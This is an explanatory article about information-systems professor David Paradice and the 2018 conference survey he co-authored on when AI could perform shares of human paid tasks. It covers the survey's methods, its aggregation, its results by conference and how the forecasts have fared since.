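# David Paradice and expert surveys for forecasting transformative AI

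## Who is David Paradice, and how did he come to work on AI forecasting?

David Paradice is a professor of information systems at Auburn University in Alabama. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, he is best known for a 2018 survey that asked attendees of three AI conferences when AI systems would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people now do for pay. The survey was part of Ross Gruetzemacher's doctoral dissertation at Auburn, which Paradice supervised. Gruetzemacher was the survey's first author, and the third author, Kang Bok Lee, taught business analytics in the same college as Paradice.

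AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how much they will then change society. Polling experts is one of its older methods, in use since at least 1972. Paradice came to the subject after three decades of research on how computers can help managers make decisions.

### A career in information systems

Paradice, an Atlanta native, earned degrees in information and computer science (1978) and industrial management (1979) at Georgia Tech. He earned a doctorate in business administration at Texas Tech in 1986, specializing in management information systems, according to *David Paradice*, his faculty profile at Auburn's Harbert College of Business. Before entering academia, he worked as a programmer and consultant at Energy Management Associates, on a team that built one of the first interactive decision support systems for electric utilities. He then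 spent 14 years at Texas A&M University and 15 at Florida State University, according to *David Paradice*, a short profile on his own blog. He became senior associate dean at Florida State.

He moved to Auburn in the fall of 2015 as an eminent scholar, a title for holders of endowed chairs, and as head of the department of aviation and supply chain management. By 2019 he was chairing the department of systems and technology, and Uzma Raja took over that post in August 2020 (McAdory, 2020, *Harbert College announces new department chairs for 2020*). That summer he also became editor-in-chief of *Foundations and Trends in Information Systems*, where he had published a long review of research ethics two years earlier.

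Paradice's latest known administrative job was interim chair of supply chain management, which he still held in early 2026. *Prominent scholar Dobrzykowski to lead supply chain management department* (Schmitt, 2026) announced his permanent successor in May. Paradice is probably still on the staff, because Auburn University's *University Emeriti*, the list of retired faculty with honorary titles, does not include him.

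Paradice's discipline is information systems, which is usually part of a business school. Its researchers study how organisations choose, build and use computer systems, and how those systems affect people's work and decisions. They are more likely than computer scientists to ask why a company ignored the output of software it had bought, rather than how to improve the algorithm. Much of Paradice's work concerns decision support systems, which give managers data and models to help them think through a choice but leave the choice to them.

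Within that area his specialty is problem formulation, which means deciding what the problem is before trying to solve it. *DSS and Multiple Perspectives of Complex Problems* (Paradice and Davis, 2008) defines it as the process of describing or modelling a problem situation. A manager who assumes that falling sales are a pricing problem will compare discounts and may never look at delivery times. The options a manager considers depend on such early assumptions, so Paradice argued in *Decision Support and Problem Formulation Activity* (2008) that software support for the early stages could matter more than help with the final choice. When he arrived at Auburn, he told the Harbert College of Business that if the question is wrong, "it doesn't matter how good the statistics are".

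An early system shows what this meant in practice. Paradice and Courtney (1986), in *Controlling Bias in User Assertions in Expert Decision Support Systems*, started from the observation that software of this kind needs to know what causes what in a business, and that it has to get this knowledge from experienced managers, whose beliefs may be biased. In their design:

- A manager enters a claim about cause and effect, for instance that advertising raises sales.
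- The system tests the claim against a database of past figures, using path analysis, a statistical method for checking whether the correlations in data fit a proposed set of causes.
- If the data do not support the claim, the manager may insist on it anyway, since a true relationship can fail a statistical test.
- Rejected claims go into a separate "rejection base", and the system tests them again as new data come in.

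The expert therefore still makes the final decision, but has to see the evidence first. Paradice worked on these themes for a long time. His page in the computer science index dblp, *David B. Paradice*, lists a 2005 article on bringing ethics into problem formulation and a 2007 article, written with Dianne Hall, on how personal values bias decisions.

### The turn to AI

Paradice's first paper with Gruetzemacher in the same index, written with Ashish Gupta, appeared in 2018 and used deep learning to find nodules in CT scans of the lungs. The forecasting papers begin in 2019, alongside two on mapping possible routes to advanced AI, and a review of language models followed. Gruetzemacher is first author of all of them. Over the same years, Paradice kept publishing with other colleagues on social networking, blockchain adoption and the teaching of analytics.

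The survey's topic probably came from Gruetzemacher, the student, rather than from Paradice's earlier research. Gruetzemacher had already written alone on AI strategy and policy in 2018, and named the forecasting of AI progress as his main research interest. Paradice's 1986 system and the 2018 survey both collect expert opinion and include some check on it, but the survey paper cites none of his previous work and mentions problem formulation only in his author biography. Neither man seems to have published an account of how the collaboration began, so the topic's origin remains an inference.

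Paradice has made very few public statements about AI on his own. The only one found, in the college's Harbert Magazine (2025), is about business strategy. He speculated that large firms would at first gain more than small ones from using AI to formulate strategy, because they have more data, and that companies whose strategy depends on a few big decisions would gain less. He also contrasted ordinary software, which a programmer debugs, with an AI system, whose errors people try to reduce with further training, more data or changed settings. No statement by him alone on AI timelines or on risks from advanced AI has been found, so the views in the joint papers can't be assumed to be his personal forecast.

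### The dissertation

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2020) set out to answer the question "How can we best forecast transformative AI?" Paradice was his advisor, and the committee included Lee, Kelly Rainer and Hall, Paradice's co-author on decision bias. For the research, Gruetzemacher travelled to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries, according to *Ross Gruetzemacher*, his biography on the site of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He now teaches at Wichita State University and directs the Transformative Futures Institute.

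The dissertation largely tests methods. Gruetzemacher used a survey, interviews and bibliometric analysis, which looks for trends in the volume and pattern of scientific publications. He also used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of what the others said. He used it to find good questions that forecasting tournaments or prediction markets could later use. That work grew into a research agenda, which Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues published without Paradice as *Forecasting AI progress* (2021).

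Gruetzemacher's main conclusion was that no single technique is enough. He proposed a "holistic" framework that combines expert judgement, statistical extrapolation, and scenario analysis, in which forecasters lay out possible developments and how they might lead to one another. *A holistic framework for forecasting transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) presents an earlier version, which draws on forecasting research and futures studies. He believed the dissertation was the first demonstration of such a framework in any field, though he also identified at least one other framework that met his criteria. He also developed two new scenario methods.

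The survey became the project's best-known product, but it was one of several sources of evidence in the dissertation. The dissertation's overall argument is that forecasters should not rely on a survey alone.

### What the forecasts are about

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) report the survey in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, where they define transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in a large portion (50% or more) of economically useful work. They add that researchers have not agreed on the threshold.

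Several older terms describe a machine's abilities rather than its effect on society. Human-level AI (HLAI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means much the same, but emphasizes that a single system can work on almost any problem. Some surveys use another variant, high-level machine intelligence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat these as overlapping "notions of AGI" and don't try to separate them.

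Any of these would count as transformative AI under their definition, but AI could be transformative without being any of them. Suppose that thousands of separate programs, each built for one task or class of tasks, together replaced people in half of all paid work. Society would change enormously, though no machine would have anything like a human's range of abilities. The researcher Eric Drexler described such a future in 2019 and called it "comprehensive AI services". Gruetzemacher (2022) defended the term "transformative AI" by arguing that AI could have very large effects without reaching human-level ability, and proposed three levels of transformation based on how much society changes.

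### The surveys that came before

Most earlier surveys had asked about the human-level end of this range. The table lists the main ones, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them. Each median is the middle of the respondents' estimates of when the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | When they expected human-level AI or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Participants in a lecture series at University College London | Most said 50 years or more |
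| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 participants at the second AGI conference | Most said within the coming decades |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 170 people, from highly cited AI authors, a Greek AI association and conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI | Median 2040 |
| Walsh, published 2018 | 200 authors from AI conferences | Median 2065 |
| | 101 robotics authors and fellows of an engineering institute | Median 2061 |
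| | 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI | Median 2039 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors from two machine learning conferences | Median 45 years, or about 2061 |

The choice of respondents explains much of the spread in forecasts. People who attend a conference on AGI presumably think it worth working on, and in the survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom the AGI groups gave the shortest timelines. They also supplied over 40% of the answers, which partly explains the median of 2040. Toby Walsh's professional groups and the machine learning authors polled by Katja Grace and colleagues gave dates within a few years of each other, in the 2060s. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, though Walsh's lay readers gave a date 25 years earlier than his experts did.

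Small samples were another weakness, most obviously in the 2009 survey by Seth Baum and colleagues, which had 21 participants. But because the group was small, the researchers could email participants further questions about the likely impact of AGI, and 18 replied.

Grace and colleagues asked half of their survey respondents for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of the event by a given year. The two formats seemed to produce different forecasts, a problem that a bigger sample would not fix. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that no statistical test had confirmed the difference and that nobody could tell which format was more accurate.

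Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would outperform humans at all jobs, a question they had worded to be logically equivalent to the one on high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 45 years for high-level machine intelligence and 120 years for all jobs. If respondents had a settled view of the future, a change in phrasing should not have moved their answers by 75 years. Perhaps the word "jobs" made them think of whole occupations, with their clients and responsibilities, while the other wording made them think of technical ability. Whatever the cause, a headline date from either question seems much less reliable once the other is known.

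### Why the team asked about shares of tasks

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee report this gap, but the reason they give for their own design is the ambiguity of "transformative AI", which covers too many possible futures for a single question. They split it into scenarios, each with a stated percentage of human tasks that AI could do at least as well as a typical human. The questionnaire left out the term "transformative AI" and every notion of AGI so that respondents would not base their forecasts on their own definitions.

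They asked about tasks rather than jobs because AI may take over some of the tasks in a job and leave the rest, which a question about whole jobs can't capture well. In their example, AI might do 50% of what a lawyer typically does without replacing the lawyer.

Another reason they included the lower percentages was that large advances in AI could change the speed of later ones, for instance if AI systems began to do AI research, or if a state launched an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. An expert who builds narrow systems may have a fair idea of when AI could do half of human tasks but little idea of what happens after that. Earlier surveys had mostly asked only about the far end of this range, by which point more of these changes could have occurred.

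The percentages are also somewhat vague. The survey defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people currently do for pay, which leaves open how to count them. Read literally, this definition gives a task that ten million people do every day the same weight as one that a few dozen specialists do once a year, so half of all tasks could be much more or much less than half of all work. Respondents estimated when it would be feasible for AI to do the tasks, while the definition of transformative AI requires that it actually replace people. A respondent could consistently expect feasibility within ten years and replacement much later, or never.

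## How was the 2018 survey run, and what did respondents forecast?

Two papers report the same survey, but they are easy to mistake for reports of separate surveys. Gruetzemacher and colleagues posted the preprint in 2019. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, presents the survey with a different framing and at least one different figure. The numbers below come from the preprint unless otherwise stated.

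### Who answered

The team recruited respondents at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were large mainstream meetings held back to back in Stockholm in July, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The third was the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI), held in Prague in August. HLAI combined the annual AGI conference with meetings on brain-inspired AI designs and on joining neural networks with logical reasoning, so its attendees were much more likely than those at the other two to have a professional interest in general intelligence.

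The researchers approached attendees at random and emailed those who agreed to take part a link and up to two reminders. They collected 406 addresses and received 203 responses, of which 164 were complete (119 from ICML and IJCAI, and 45 from HLAI). The completion rate of 40.4% leaves out people who declined in person, so the share of everyone approached who completed the survey was probably lower.

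The preprint gives completion rates of 37.5% for ICML and IJCAI together and 50.6% for HLAI, which don't match its own counts. The team lists 286 addresses from Stockholm (ICML and IJCAI) and 120 from Prague (HLAI), which would make the rates 41.6% (119 of 286) and 37.5% (45 of 120). The published rates would be right if the same 406 addresses had split 317 to 89, so the error may be in the address counts. The discrepancy doesn't change the forecasts, but it leaves unclear which group had the higher completion rate. A much higher rate at HLAI would suggest that people with a strong interest in advanced AI were more likely to finish the survey, and the same could be true within each conference.

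### What the survey asked

The questionnaire had eight questions about AI, six on human tasks and two on computing power. The team refined them in interviews with machine learning experts. Four more questions tested calibration, meaning how well a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

The opening question asked what percentage of human tasks AI systems could feasibly complete at present, in five years and in ten years. The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. Individual answers covered the entire possible range, even for the present, so respondents must have disagreed about what existing AI could do or how to count tasks, and not just about the speed of future progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accepted that this spread made the answers of little value for quantitative forecasting.

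They nevertheless saw "some sort of consensus" in how the distribution changed shape. Answers for the present and for five years ahead bunched at the low end, with a tail of high ones, while answers for ten years ahead bunched at the high end. This reading seems too generous, because answers on a scale that stops at 100% tend to bunch towards the top once the typical answer passes the middle, whether or not respondents agree.

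Each of the other five task questions described a scenario and asked in how many years its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In three scenarios, AI systems could collectively do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks. The team calls these the narrow scenarios because many specialised systems together would be enough. In the other two, a broadly capable system, meaning a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of tasks, could do 90% or 99% of human tasks. The team did not include a 50% version because it did not envision a broadly capable system that could do only half of human tasks.

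Respondents saw the scenarios in ascending order, from 50% to 99%, so their early answers may have anchored the later ones. The scenarios also asked only for years, not probabilities, which probably mattered more. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 round of the survey by Grace and colleagues, which again asked half of the respondents for years and half for probabilities. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 50%, so the 50% point was twice as far away when respondents gave probabilities.

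### The forecasts

The table gives the median answers in years from 2018. The last two columns summarise the 50% answers in other ways.

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Mean answer for 50% | Median aggregate forecast for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 22.0 | 11.6 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems | 10 | 25 | 50 | 65.2 | 24.8 |
| 90% of tasks, broadly capable system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 60.6 | 33.2 |
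| 99% of tasks, narrow systems | 25 | 50 | 99 | 78.1 | 50.4 |
| 99% of tasks, broadly capable system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 106.2 | 56.5 |

By these medians, AI would have an even chance of being able to do half of human tasks by 2028, 90% by 2043 and 99% by 2068. Requiring a single system to do the tasks adds 7.5 years to the forecast for 90% of tasks but nothing to the forecast for 99%. Perhaps respondents thought the last few tasks would need general ability anyway. Many of the medians are round numbers such as 25, 50 and 100, which suggests that respondents made rough guesses rather than using detailed models.

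The first row can be checked against the opening question. If AI can do 40% of tasks after five years and 60% after ten, linear interpolation gives 50% at about seven and a half years, compared with 10 years in the scenario question. The gap is small given how widely the answers varied, and the opening question did not specify a probability.

Medians summarize these forecasts better than means, which are 1.5 to 2.6 times as large because a few very distant dates raise them. The team treated answers above 5,000 years as "never" and excluded them, but an answer of exactly 5,000 would have stayed in. Among 150 respondents, one such answer would add about 33 years to the mean and hardly move the median.

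The means are also in an impossible order. A broadly capable system that can do 90% of human tasks is itself an AI system, so AI systems collectively must reach 90% at the same time or earlier. Yet the mean forecast for a 50% chance is 60.6 years for the single system and 65.2 years for AI systems collectively. The means for the 10% and 90% chances are also reversed, though none of the medians are. Excluding "never" answers may have contributed, since a respondent could answer "never" for a harder scenario and drop out of its mean, while their huge answer for an easier one still counted.

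### From individual answers to a group forecast

Each respondent's answers gave only three points on a timeline, so the team fitted a curve to them to get a probability for every future year. The team then combined the curves.

The researchers used the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, which can't be negative and may have a long tail. Two numbers, the shape and the scale, define each curve, and the scale stretches it along the time axis. The researchers fitted the curves by least squares, which means finding the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers.

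Take a respondent who answered 10, 25 and 50 years, which are also the medians for narrow systems doing 90% of tasks. A gamma distribution with shape 3 and scale 9.35 years fits these answers closely. For shape 3, the probability that the event has happened by year t is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t / 9.35.

At 25 years, x is about 2.67 and P is 50%. The curve reaches 10% at 10.3 years and 90% at 49.8 years, so it is within a few months of the respondent's answers.

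Other sets of answers fit less well. Adamczewski points out that a curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but generally not three. In the 2023 data, most of the fits were acceptable, but some were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, the group forecast hardly changed, so the gamma curves are probably not a serious problem for the 2018 results either.

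The team combined the curves by taking the median of the respondents' probabilities for each future year. Suppose there are only three respondents. A expects the event soon, B is the person described above, and C is very unsure. The figures for A and C are invented, but each row follows a gamma curve.

| | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | 95% | almost 100% |
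| B | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| C | 15% | 34% | 57% |
| Median | 15% | 50% | 90% |
| Mean | 23% | 60% | 82% |

The median aggregate forecast connects the medians for all years. It matches C's forecast at 10 years and B's at 25 and 50, so it need not match any one person's view overall. It is also less sensitive to extreme answers than the mean. If A were certain that the event would happen within two years, the mean row would rise but the median row would stay the same.

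Grace and colleagues used the mean in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), as most such studies do. In the example, the mean starts above the median and ends below it, and Adamczewski found the same pattern across the 2023 questions. The median therefore gives a more confident forecast from the same answers, so part of any difference between the 2016 and 2018 surveys could come from the different ways of combining answers.

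Whether the extra confidence is justified depends on the experts. Hora and colleagues proposed the method in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013). They showed that it gives better calibrated forecasts than averaging probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated. AI researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so they are hardly independent. Adamczewski also chose the median, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

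The median aggregate and the plain median differ in the forecast table mostly because the fitted curves don't pass exactly through respondents' answers. If they did, the two would be almost equal, because taking the median across years or across probabilities gives the same result. The largest difference is 6.5 years, for a broadly capable system that can do 99% of tasks. The survey can therefore appear in the literature with different dates. AI Impacts, a group that compiles AI timeline surveys, lists it with a 50% date of 2074, which matches the aggregate of 56.5 years, while the plain median gives 2068.

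The team also drew 95% confidence bands around its aggregate curves by bootstrapping, which means resampling the existing respondents 10,000 times and recalculating the curves each time. These bands show how much the group forecast might change with a different sample from the same population. The disagreement among respondents, which the bands do not measure, was far larger.

### Which respondents gave earlier dates

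Gruetzemacher and colleagues then tested whether forecasts varied with respondents' occupational role, region of residence, conference and gender. They excluded seven respondents whose jobs, such as sales or journalism, did not make them experts, and ran a regression on the other 157. A regression estimates how each characteristic relates to the forecasts while holding the others fixed.

For each scenario they modelled the logarithm of the answer for a 50% probability and, as a measure of uncertainty, the logarithm of the gap between the 90% and 10% answers. They estimated the two equations together with a method called seemingly unrelated regressions. Since both equations contain the same characteristics, this gives the same coefficients as two ordinary regressions.

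A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio between the original numbers. For a broadly capable system that can do 99% of tasks, the HLAI coefficient is −0.774. If the logarithms are natural, HLAI attendees gave forecasts about 54% shorter than otherwise similar ICML and IJCAI attendees, since e^(−0.774) is about 0.46. For example, if an ICML or IJCAI attendee expected such a system in 60 years, a similar HLAI attendee would expect it in about 28.

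The preprint does not specify the base of the logarithms, but the team used the statistical software R, where natural logarithms are the default. Natural logarithms also fit the 2020 article better. In that article, the HLAI group's median for 90% of tasks is 15 years, compared with 25 for the whole sample, while base-10 logarithms would imply forecasts almost 80% shorter for that scenario.

| Scenario | HLAI coefficient (50% answer) | p-value | 50% answer shorter by | Gap between 10% and 90% answers narrower by |
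|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | −0.378 | 0.061 | 31% | 41% |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | −0.676 | 0.002 | 49% | 57% |
| 90% of tasks, broad | −0.687 | below 0.001 | 50% | 51% |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | −0.624 | 0.002 | 46% | 46% |
| 99% of tasks, broad | −0.774 | below 0.001 | 54% | 53% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. In the preprint's abstract, the team calls the effect of the conference statistically significant for all forecasts. The p-value for the 50% scenario is 0.061, which is significant at a 10% threshold but not at the usual 5%. The evidence is much stronger for the other four results.

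None of the other characteristics clearly mattered. Four of their 90 regression coefficients have p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, compared with nine of the ten coefficients for the conference. The effect of gender was hard to test because the sample had only seven women. All the characteristics together explained between 6% and 16% of the variation in answers, so most of the disagreement was between people with similar jobs who lived in the same region and went to the same conference.

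The team also concluded that HLAI attendees were less uncertain. The gap between their answers was smaller in absolute terms, but someone who halves all three answers also halves the gap between them. In both 99% scenarios and for the broad system at 90%, the gap shrank by almost the same proportion as the forecast. Relative to the length of their timelines, HLAI attendees were therefore about as uncertain as everyone else in these scenarios, and only somewhat more certain in the other two.

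The regression doesn't show why the groups differed. HLAI attendees may know more about the route to general intelligence, or people who already expect it soon may be more likely to attend. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the headline medians depend on the mix of respondents, and 27% of respondents came from HLAI. A sample drawn only from ICML and IJCAI would probably have given later dates for the more extreme scenarios.

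### What changed in the 2020 article

For the journal article, the team shifted the paper's focus from transformative AI to work. They replaced "experts" with "practitioners" and presented the five scenarios as cases of extreme labor displacement, which they said previous research had ignored. In the conclusion, they urged researchers who study the future of work to take these scenarios more seriously.

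The survey questions don't fully support the article's new vocabulary. The article's highlights, a short list of main points, describe the HLAI group's 15-year median as a forecast of "90% labor displacement from AI", but respondents had estimated only feasibility. The team had been more careful in the preprint, writing that the study was not designed to support conclusions about economic impact.

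The article also emphasizes the early tail of the forecasts more. Its first highlight is a 1-in-10 chance that AI will outperform humans at 90% of human tasks within the decade, which comes from the 10-year median in the forecast table. This is reasonable because a 10% chance of such a large change is worth preparing for even if the median date is decades away.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report in the article that the conference groups made similar forecasts for the current decade but differed on the more extreme scenarios. This account fits the data better than the preprint's claim about all forecasts. The statement about the decade probably refers to the opening question on the share of tasks, for which the preprint does not compare the groups.

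Most of the other figures agree, apart from rounding 21.5% up to 22%. The exception is the 10% forecast for 99% of tasks, which is 15 years in the article's abstract but 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broadly capable one in the preprint's table. A mix-up seems more likely than a reanalysis, because the medians for a 50% probability stayed at 25 and 50 years. The 15 years may come from the preprint's 10% forecast for a broadly capable system that can do 90% of tasks, which is also 15 years, but this is unconfirmed. The preprint's figures are safer to use because the fitted curves give similar values of 22 and 28 years.

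## How reliable were the forecasts, and how have they fared?

Most of the survey's forecasts concern the 2040s or later, so it is too early to judge them, but some of the shorter-range ones can now be checked. Respondents greatly overestimated how fast the computing power used to train AI would grow, and their median estimate that AI could do 40% of human tasks by 2023 was probably too high. Their estimate of 60% by 2028 can't be judged yet.

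### Optimists and "never" answers

HLAI attendees gave much earlier dates than the others, possibly because people who already expect general intelligence soon are more likely to attend. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives another reason they may be too optimistic: people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Both reasons also apply, probably more weakly, to ICML and IJCAI attendees, who chose careers in AI too, so leaving out the HLAI group would reduce this bias but not remove it.

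Another problem, which works in the opposite direction, is that the published medians describe only people who thought the scenario would happen eventually. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded answers they treated as "never". Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one such answer, and some of them confirmed in the comment box that they meant "never". All 15 gave such an answer for both 99% scenarios, eight for a broadly capable system that can do 90% of tasks, six for narrow systems at 90% and five for narrow systems at 50%.

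A median can include answers of "never" because never is later than any date. The median of all 164 answers falls just after the 82nd, which is at about the 55th percentile of the 149 answers that gave a date. The preprint doesn't list individual answers, so the new median can only be estimated roughly. If the answers for narrow systems at 99% followed a lognormal curve (a common shape for skewed data) with the published median of 50 years and mean of 78, including "never" would raise the median to about 56 years. The median could also stay at 50 if many people gave exactly that answer.

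The omission would matter more for a forecast that averages probabilities, because counting the 15 as 0% in every year would keep the average from ever exceeding 91%.

### Were the respondents good forecasters?

The four calibration questions were meant to help assess how reliable the forecasts were. Two were about self-driving cars, one was about milestones at the AI company DeepMind, and the last differed by location. In Stockholm it was whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and in Prague it was whether deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) would affect the coming US elections.

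Some of the events had not yet happened when the team wrote the preprint, so they tried a shortcut they called "naive calibration". They assumed that nobody without inside information should be completely certain about the future, and flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had answered 0% or 100% to at least one calibration question. They then added the flag to their regression to see whether it was related to the forecasts.

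It had no clear relationship with the dates people gave, but it was related to the width of their ranges in the two 99% scenarios. For a broadly capable system, the coefficient of 0.609 means one group's gap between the 10% and 90% answers was about 84% wider than the other's (p = 0.011). The preprint does not specify which group had the wider gap. It would make sense if people who avoided complete certainty gave wider ranges.

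Gruetzemacher and colleagues called the results inconclusive, because the flag seemed to improve the model for a broadly capable system at 99% but not clearly elsewhere. There are also errors in how they reported the test:

- They wrote that adding the flag slightly reduced the p-values for the HLAI group. In their table, all ten p-values went up, so the evidence for a conference effect became slightly weaker.
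- The share of variation explained by the original model is identical to four decimal places for the two 99% scenarios, which looks like a copying mistake. One of these rows is the basis for the claimed improvement.
- In several other cases that share fell after they added the flag. An extra variable can't lower the ordinary version of this statistic on the same data, so the table may show an adjusted version or use different samples.

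A more basic flaw is that the shortcut can flag good forecasts and miss bad ones. Someone who thought there was a 0.3% chance of a fully self-driving car by 2021 might reasonably have typed 0 and been flagged, while someone who answered 60% would have passed.

The outcomes are now known for most of the questions:

| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within a limited area or set of conditions, available by the end of 2019 | Depends on "available". Waymo gave some driverless rides to selected users in Phoenix in 2019, but opened the service to the public only in October 2020. |
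| Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere a person can, available by the end of 2021 | No |
| OpenAI beats a professional Dota 2 team | Not at The International, the game's main tournament, in August 2018, where its system lost both matches. It beat the reigning champions in April 2019. |
| Deepfakes affect the 2018 US elections | No known case |

The level 5 result is the clearest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), whose survey began in October 2025, still presented robotaxis that can drive anywhere humans can as part of a scenario for 2030.

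The respondents still can't be scored on these outcomes, because the preprint leaves out the probabilities they gave. Even with those probabilities, four questions would be too few to measure calibration.

### The forecast about computing power

The two questions on computing power are a better test. Respondents saw a chart from OpenAI, which had found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous six years. They estimated the probability that this trend would continue for five years and for ten. The group forecast for ten years was more than 75%.

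Ten years is 120 months, or about 34 doublings, which multiplies the starting amount by roughly 20 billion. If a training run cost $1 million in 2018 and each calculation became 100 times cheaper over the decade, a run at the end of the decade would still cost about $200 trillion, more than twice the world's annual economic output in 2018.

Training computation has grown very fast, but much more slowly than the trend that respondents thought would probably continue. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or doubled every five to six months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1 million to 10 million in ten years. Under the trend respondents had in mind, the factor would be at least 2,000 times as large.

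The respondents may have misunderstood the question. The preprint's caption refers to "continuing exponential increases" in computing resources, so they could have meant only that growth would stay exponential at some rate. If so, they have been right so far. If they did mean the 3.5-month rate, most of them can't have done the simple arithmetic needed to see what it implied. This is a reason to be careful with their answers about the 2060s, which are much harder to work out.

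The other question was how much faster AI research would go if every researcher had unlimited computing power. Of the respondents, 51.2% said the pace would at least double. Nobody can score this forecast, but it suggests many respondents thought ideas or data limited progress, as well as computing power.

### Can AI do 40% of human tasks?

The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 40% of human tasks by mid-2023 and 60% by mid-2028. No one has measured this share directly. Researchers usually test samples of tasks, ask about time saved or record how much automation workplaces already use. Four measures come closest:

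- **Time saved.** Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a language model alone could help US workers do about 15% of their tasks much faster at the same quality, or 47% to 56% with additional software built around it. A task that a person does in half the time still needs the person, so these figures should be higher than the survey's measure.
- **Quality on desk work.** GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare AI output with a human expert's work without knowing which is which. The best model at release was at least as good in just under half of the comparisons, and OpenAI reported about 71% for a newer model that December. The tasks are well specified and almost entirely digital.
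- **Whole projects.** The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real freelance projects, such as design and video work. In October 2025 the best AI agent finished 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept. That result is more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since.
- **Automation in use.** According to SHRM's *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* (2026), a report from the main US association for human resources staff, 20% of US employment is at least half automated. This weights jobs by how many people do them, and it describes what employers already automate rather than what AI could do.

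The gap between 71% and 2.5% shows how much the results depend on the choice of task. A GDPval task comes with its instructions and files, while a freelance project may involve many steps, any of which can ruin the result. The survey's "human tasks" include both, as well as physical work such as cleaning a hotel room or fitting a pipe.

On this evidence, 40% looks too high for 2023. The 2023 estimate reaches that level only by counting tasks that a person does faster with help, and robots could do few manual tasks as well as a typical worker. But someone who counted thousands of small office tasks separately could defend a higher figure.

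The forecast for 2028 is harder to judge. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave an average probability of 14% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. That is lower than the 50% chance the 2018 survey gave to AI being able to do half of human tasks by 2028, but the rapid scenario requires more, including performance as cheap and reliable as a human's.

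Recent experience suggests that such caution may be a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records on geopolitical questions. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Todd's comparison doesn't cover the 2018 survey, but it makes the 60% forecast more plausible than it would have seemed in 2023.

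### Capability is not displacement

Employment figures can't show whether the forecasts were accurate, because the survey was not about employment, as the preprint acknowledges. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) reproduces the wording, which told respondents to "Think feasibility". The wording also set no condition about cost, so a system that did a task as well as a typical person at ten times the price would have counted.

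Nontechnical barriers, such as clients who prefer a person, can keep people in work after AI becomes able to do their tasks. SHRM found that 60.4% of US employment has at least one such barrier. Only 5.1% is both at least half automated and free of these barriers, about a quarter of the 20% above. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI will change the value of different kinds of human expertise, not simply eliminate jobs, and that it is very hard to predict which occupations will do well.

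The employment data so far fit this picture. As Karger and colleagues recount, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed US occupations had fallen 13% relative to other workers. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19%, but found no widespread displacement. Humlum and Vestergaard saw a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of US occupations had hardly changed.

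The data don't show whether AI can do something like 40% of tasks by now. The small effect on employment could mean that it can't, or that it can but most of the effect has yet to arrive or never will.

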